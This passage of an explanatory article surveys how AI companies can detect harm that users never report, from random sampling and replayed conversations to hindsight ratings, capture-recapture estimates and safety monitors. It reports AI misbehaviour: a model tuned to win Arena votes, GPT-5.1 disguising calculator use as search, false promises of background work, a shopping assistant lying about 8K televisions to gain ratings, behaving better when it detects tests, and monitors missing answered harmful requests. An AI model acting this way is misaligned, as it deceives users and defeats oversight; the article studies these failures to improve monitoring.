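Only the company can do every step, because it holds the ratings, the reward models and the versions of the model from each stage of training. The outside researchers worked mostly with public datasets, in which volunteers or paid annotators compared answers. None of the seven datasets studied by Movva and colleagues contains the thumbs ratings that ChatGPT or Claude users give. A company could apply the same method to those unpaired ratings by matching conversations on the same subject that received opposite ratings and comparing the answers.

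Outsiders can still learn a lot from a model's answers. In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, while a different, experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena, and users noticed that the two behaved differently. The Arena version was no longer available, but the site's operators had published a set of its answers. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts and compared the two sets of answers. The strength score for length was 0.97, which means the Arena version gave the longer answer in at least 97% of pairs. It was also far more enthusiastic (0.95) and used much more bold and italic text (0.96).

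Arena voters reward length and formatting, so these results are consistent with a model tuned to win their votes. But the same differences could have come from a reward model trained on other people's preferences, or from instructions to be lively.

An outsider could likewise have counted ChatGPT's mentions of goblins and perhaps noticed that they clustered in the Nerdy personality, but could not have seen which reward favoured them. Flattery is even harder to trace to a reward, because some models already flatter users before preference training begins.

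Companies could make outside checks easier without releasing anyone's conversations by publishing a table of how often each feature appears in preferred and rejected answers, split by subject. Researchers could then see, for example, whether a company's ratings favour reassuring answers about medicines, though they would still have to trust its choice of features and the accuracy of its labels.

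## What can reveal harm that users do not report?

An audit of ratings covers only the conversations that somebody rated, so a company has to search for harm that users neither rate nor report. A study of hospitals shows how much such a search can find. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) used a review of 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals, in which nurses and doctors had found 498 injuries caused by medical care. Complaints, legal claims and staff incident reports together covered 18 of those injuries, or 3.6%. People had filed 422 reports about patients in the sample, but most were about something other than these injuries.

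American hospitals did better, but their own systems still missed about half of the injuries that outside reviewers had identified, according to *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events*, a report by the US health department's inspector general. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that in 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm.

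Evidence about AI is thinner. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 publicly documented AI failures and found that in 19 of them no monitoring alert fired, so people learned of the fault through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The sample can't include failures that nobody discovered. Public incident databases also have gaps because they rely on news reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that they over-represent sudden, dramatic events and under-represent slow, diffuse harm.

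### Reading a random sample

In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, whether or not the user was pleased. If a share p of conversations is harmful, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

which reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. The fault in the earlier worked example affected 0.8% of conversations and took 28 days to show up in complaints. A random sample of 375 conversations would probably include at least one case, provided that whoever read it recognised the harm.

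The sample can be even smaller if staff know which subject the faulty answers concern. If they all concern medicines, which make up 5% of traffic, 16% of conversations about medicines are affected. A pharmacist who read 20 random conversations about medicines would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one faulty answer.

Detecting rare harms requires far larger samples. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a sample of 100,000 conversations gives a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. People can't read that many, so companies use classifiers to search them, and need to know what the classifiers miss.

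Suppose software checks 100,000 conversations and flags 600. Staff read all 600 and judge 300 to be harmful. They also read 1,000 of the 99,400 conversations that the software passed and find two more harmful ones, which suggests about 199 among those it passed. The estimated total is 499, so the software found roughly 60% of the harmful conversations. Because the 199 rests on only two cases, the true total could be from about 320 to 1,020. Without the sample of passed conversations, the company would have reported 300 and not known that the figure was low.

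### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Before releasing a model, OpenAI estimates how much forbidden content it will produce, using a method called deployment simulation. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. Automatic graders then count the faults in the new answers.

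OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before release and compared them with what happened afterwards. Across all the releases, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15. The worst errors were about ten times larger. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

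GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Users had little chance of noticing this fault, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". OpenAI says that an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release.

The method can find only mistakes that its graders recognise. If a grader thinks it is reasonable for a man with normal readings to stop his blood pressure tablets, replaying his conversation many times won't reveal the mistake. Because the method regenerates only one answer, it also can't show how a user would have reacted or what would have happened next.

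### Looking for conversations that turn sour

OpenAI also looks for signs of harm in how users' moods change. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI judges found conversations in which the user became more upset, then assessed whether ChatGPT had caused it. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave in these conversations as in others. In one, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted whole rows when the user may have meant only some cells.

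The search can find users who haven't pressed a button and don't know that the model is at fault, but only if they become unhappy. The man with the tablets was relieved, so the search would have skipped him. The search can also miss harm to other people. One flagged user had asked for help with a message pleading for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges found this conversation only because the user's own messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". A random sample would have included such conversations whatever the user's mood.

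### Testing the live system

At regular intervals, a live test sends prepared questions through the same servers, instructions and filters as users' messages and compares the answers with known good ones. It needs no users, and because the questions and marking stay the same, it avoids the rising standards and weekly swings that make complaints hard to interpret.

Live tests are good at finding broad faults. Suppose the model normally answers 90% of the test questions correctly, and a bad server lowers that to 60%. If 16% of requests go to the bad server, the overall score falls by 4.8 points, and about 350 questions are enough to detect the drop at the usual threshold of three standard deviations. If only 0.8% go there, the score falls by 0.24 points, and detecting the drop takes about 140,000 questions. But engineers, unlike users, can choose where a question goes, and testing each group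 of servers separately would expose a fault this large with about ten questions per group.

The tests also have to resemble real use. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional test questions. A model that detects a test may behave better than it does with users, and a bare question about blood pressure tablets may not prompt the flattery that a proud, hopeful message does. One remedy is to build live tests from real conversations for which an expert has written the correct answers.

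### Planting complaints

A company can test its own reporting system by having staff write realistic complaints, send them through the ordinary channels, and record how many reach an engineer and how long they take. The staff who sort complaints should not know which ones are planted, and the company has to remove the planted ones from its counts and training data afterwards.

If 34 of 100 planted complaints reach engineers, and engineers have received 20 real ones about a fault, then about 59 users probably sent one (20 / 0.34). This estimate leaves out users who never complained. Five of the eight steps in the earlier chain from harm to an engineer come before a complaint reaches any company. If 70% of cases got through each of these five steps, only 17% of the people harmed would send a complaint, and the 59 complaints would represent about 350 people. Planted complaints are also likely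 to be clearer than real ones, so the 34% is probably too high.

### Asking again later

To detect harm that appears after a conversation ends, the company has to pick users at random and ask them a few weeks later what they did with the advice and what happened. It should ask for facts rather than whether they are satisfied, because the man would have said he still was. If it had asked for his latest blood pressure reading, he might have taken one.

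Many people won't answer a survey. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and asked them again about a year later. Only 439 (37%) replied the second time. If a company surveyed 1,000 users with the same response rate, and 37 of the 371 who replied reported harm, that would be 10% of the replies. The true share among all 1,000 could be as low as 3.7%, if none of the non-respondents were harmed, or as high as 66.6%, if all of them were. The study corrected statistically for the missing people, but the correction depends on assumptions about why they left. With a survey, unlike a rating button, a company knows whom it asked, so it can make a special effort to reach a small random sample of those who didn't reply.

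Later questions also don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested this by randomly assigning people to give up AI assistants, and surveyed the participants over three weeks and again two weeks later. Giving up the assistants made people less lonely and more sociable. Few users could have reported this harm, because they would have had to know how lonely they would be without the assistants. Such experiments are expensive and don't identify which of a company's answers did the damage, but they are the best way to measure slow effects.

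### Rating an answer once the outcome is known

Later knowledge can also improve training. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that people who rate advice on the spot are really rating their own forecast of how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that forecast. In their terms, an immediate rating measures

foresight value = expected benefit, judged by what the user believes after the conversation

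when the company should want

hindsight value = expected benefit, judged by a forecast that the conversation couldn't influence

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people be harmed to collect better ratings is wrong. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate what the user would do and what would happen as a result, and collect the rating afterwards. The simulation may be inaccurate, but a chatbot can't get a better rating by making false promises if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on them.

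The researchers tested this with a shopping assistant. Each simulated customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products whose features only the assistant could see. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase failed the requirement scored −1. A purchase that met the requirement scored the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1. A language model larger than the ones being trained played the customer and gave the ratings. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training small Llama models, with ratings given either immediately or after the simulated outcome.

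During training on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction kept rising while their true benefit fell below zero. One assistant claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did. During training on hindsight ratings, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

Then 200 people each used one of the two assistants and rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product.

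| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for monitoring. The two assistants would look the same on a dashboard of immediate ratings, even though the first left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

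This case was easy because one fact determined whether the purchase was good, and people learned it within minutes. Liang and colleagues concede that harder situations, with long chains of cause and effect, will need more elaborate simulations. For medical advice, the simulation would have to reflect the fact that blood pressure usually rises again when people stop taking their tablets. If the simulator made the same mistake as the chatbot, it would predict that the man would stay healthy, and the hindsight rating would be as wrong as his thumbs-up. A company could reduce that risk by basing the simulated outcomes on medical records or published trials.

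### Estimating what two channels both miss

Suppose a company's sampling finds 200 harmful conversations and its users report 50, of which 10 are in both lists. Sampling found 10 of the 50 reported cases, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all the harm, the total is 200 / 0.2 = 1,000. In general,

estimated total = (found by first channel × found by second channel) / found by both

The two channels together found 240 different cases, so both missed about 760. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count cases of disease. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version by Chapman, which adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result. Here, this version gives an estimated total of 931 cases, with a 95% range from about 480 to 1,380. The range is wide because only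 ten cases appeared in both channels.

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists the conditions for a sound estimate. The population must be clearly defined, staff must be able to tell when two records describe the same case, the channels must be independent, and each channel must be equally likely to find every case. The last two are doubtful for AI harm, because reviewers often notice the same mistakes that users do. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate is too low when a case in one source is more likely to be in the other.

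Both situations in the table would produce the counts of 200, 50 and 10. In each, users report 50 of the 500 cases they notice and none of the harm they like, and sampling finds 100 cases of each kind.

| How well sampling works | Harm that users notice | Harm that users like | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 20% of both kinds | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Finds 20% of the first and 2% of the second | 500 | 5,000 | 5,500 |

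The estimate is 1,000 in both rows. It is correct in the first row, even though users never report the harm they like, because only one channel needs to find every kind of harm equally well. So it is worth having experts read the sample in a sensitive subject. A classifier that recognises only obvious harm would produce the second row.

The error is large in the Dutch hospital figures. Staff reported ten injuries and patients reported nine, with one reported by both, making 18 in all. From these counts, the simple formula gives an estimated total of 90 and Chapman's version gives 54, but the record review had found 498. Staff and patients evidently missed many of the same injuries.

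With a third channel, the company can check whether any two are linked. The French review recommends at least three channels but found only one study that had used three databases.

### Can an AI judge take the user's place?

A company could worry less about silent users if a strong language model could recognise bad answers by itself. In the best test so far, by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, models repaired more faulty answers when they saw the user's comment. The researchers then asked an LLM judge to compare answers written with and without the comment, using cases where only the answer written with it had fixed a real problem. The judge picked the repaired answer in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Otherwise, it called a tie or preferred the answer that was still wrong.

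The 34% may understate the judge's ability, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on which version had fixed a real problem (a kappa of 0.24). On planted errors, where agreement was strong (a kappa of 0.81), the judge chose correctly 81% of the time for the small model, compared with the 55% mentioned earlier for the large one.

The difference between 55% and 81% suggests that judges fail when they are not much more capable than the model they judge. The judge was far more capable than the small model and could detect most of its mistakes, but it was only slightly more capable than the large one. When the small model judged its own revisions, it was right 68% of the time. The large model was also a worse judge of problems that it couldn't fix without help. Revisions made with comments more often changed the content, while those made without comments more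 often changed the style, and the judge favoured changes in style. A company's best model is therefore likely to miss important errors when it judges its own work.

Even an objection with about as much information as a thumbs-down helped. When the comment said only that the answer was wrong, the large model's success rate on planted errors rose from 86% to 90% and the small model's from 49% to 60%.

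Judges can catch some harm that users don't report, because they read conversations nobody complained about and may know things the user doesn't. Sheahan found some faults that seemed imperceptible to the users involved, and newer judges rated severity more accurately than older ones. But a judge can't know that a user felt a different earthquake from the one ChatGPT described unless the user says so.

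### What safety monitors and risk detectors miss

Companies also run automatic monitors that try to catch dangerous requests or answers as they occur. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a simple monitor that uses a second model to score the conversation as it unfolds and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using labelled examples so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. The monitor kept to that rate, and it caught nearly all the harm when the second model was trained for the task, but under 80% when it was a general-purpose model.

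Those figures count every catch equally, including requests that the chatbot would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested several monitors and found that all of them did worse on the harmful requests a model answers than on those it refuses. Combining monitors barely helped, because they tended to miss the same requests. Further training narrowed the gap but caused some extra false alarms. The main experiments used one chatbot and single English messages, so the size of the gap may differ for other chatbots, other languages and longer conversations. But a company shouldn't treat two such monitors as independent channels, because an estimate of total harm based on their overlap would be too low.

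Monitors of this kind look for people asking for something dangerous, which is no help with a lonely user who grows dependent on a chatbot. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, argue that psychological harm can't be read off a single message, because it depends on the person and builds up over time. The team, at Microsoft, instead looks for eight things a chatbot might do that could plausibly lead to harm:

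- claiming to be conscious, to have emotions, to have a body, or to have lived a human life (four separate factors)
- asking the user to stay or come back for the chatbot's own sake
- presenting itself as better than human company
- promising to agree with the user whatever happens
- helping the user to invade somebody's privacy

A lightweight classifier screens every answer and passes the suspicious ones to an LLM judge, and the system flags an answer only if both detect a problem. On answers labelled by a person, 86% of the flags were correct and the system found 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight factors. On a sample of ordinary conversations, the screening cut judge calls by 97%, which makes it practical to check a lot of traffic.

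The system flagged 1.5% of answers in the ordinary conversations and 14.9% in a collection of conversations linked to delusions. In that collection the flags came in clusters. After an answer that encouraged attachment, the next was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same. Akpinar and colleagues therefore suggest watching for repeated flags across a conversation, since one affectionate remark is probably harmless.

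The team acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that these clusters predict harm to users. The training answers came from artificial conversations and were labelled by LLM judges. One person labelled a selection of 644 answers to check those labels and test the detectors, which were weak at finding claimed emotions. In chats with a companion app, the judge often flagged role-play as a claim to have a body, and the team says that more human labelling is needed to tell whether it was right. The list also leaves out flattery and bad advice that stop short of a promise to agree, so the detectors would not flag the man's conversation. They are suited to finding gradual dependence, and a company could test them by comparing their flags with users' answers to later questions about loneliness.

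### Privacy

Sampling exposes the conversations of people who did not choose to share them, whereas people who report a conversation usually did. The most useful conversations to read are often the most private. Rarer harms also take more conversations to find, about 3,000 for a fault that affects one conversation in a thousand and three million for one that affects one in a million.

OpenAI replays only conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and removes identifying details first. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that the system can't yet process conversations with attached files, so its estimates describe only part of the traffic. If the man had attached a photograph of his blood pressure monitor, the system would have excluded his conversation. Users who opt out may also discuss different things from those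 who don't, which would reintroduce the selection bias that the method is meant to avoid.

Akpinar and colleagues mainly examine the chatbot's answers, and suggest checking the detector on synthetic and public data so that staff needn't routinely read private conversations. But they warn that its probability estimates may not carry over to real traffic, and a company that never reads its own conversations won't find out whether they do. They also say the flags should not be used to judge individual users.

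Public data can replace some private sampling. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. The predicted fault rates were typically within about a factor of three of the actual rates. For six kinds of fault related to agentic work, such as misreporting finished tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Outsiders can therefore use this method for ordinary chat, but it predicts faults in newer uses poorly.

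Removing identities makes the two-channel estimate harder, because staff must recognise the same case in both lists. A company could match cases using a random code for each conversation, then delete the link to the account. It could also pay a panel of volunteers to share their conversations and answer later questions. The volunteers wouldn't be typical users, but staff could find out what happened after they received advice.

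### Matching the channel to the harm

| Harm | Most suitable channel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Broken code or other mistakes users can see | Users' reports | Reports get lost, which planted complaints can measure |
| Worse answers from some servers | Live tests sent to each group of servers | Covers only the kinds of question in the test |
| Confident, pleasing, wrong advice | Random sample by subject, read by an expert | Exposes private conversations |
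| Advice that fails weeks later | Questions about the outcome | Many people don't reply |
| Harm to somebody other than the user | Random sample | The conversation gives only the user's side |
| Growing dependence or loneliness | Repeated risk flags, and experiments with a comparison group | Slow, and the flags are unproven |
| Very rare, severe failures | Tests designed to provoke them | Somebody has to think of the failure first |

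A company that could add only one of these methods to its ratings should probably have an expert read a small random sample of conversations about health, relationships and other subjects where users can't check the answers. Reading a few hundred conversations a month would cost little and affect few users' privacy. The company could also check its classifiers, reports and ratings against the expert's findings.
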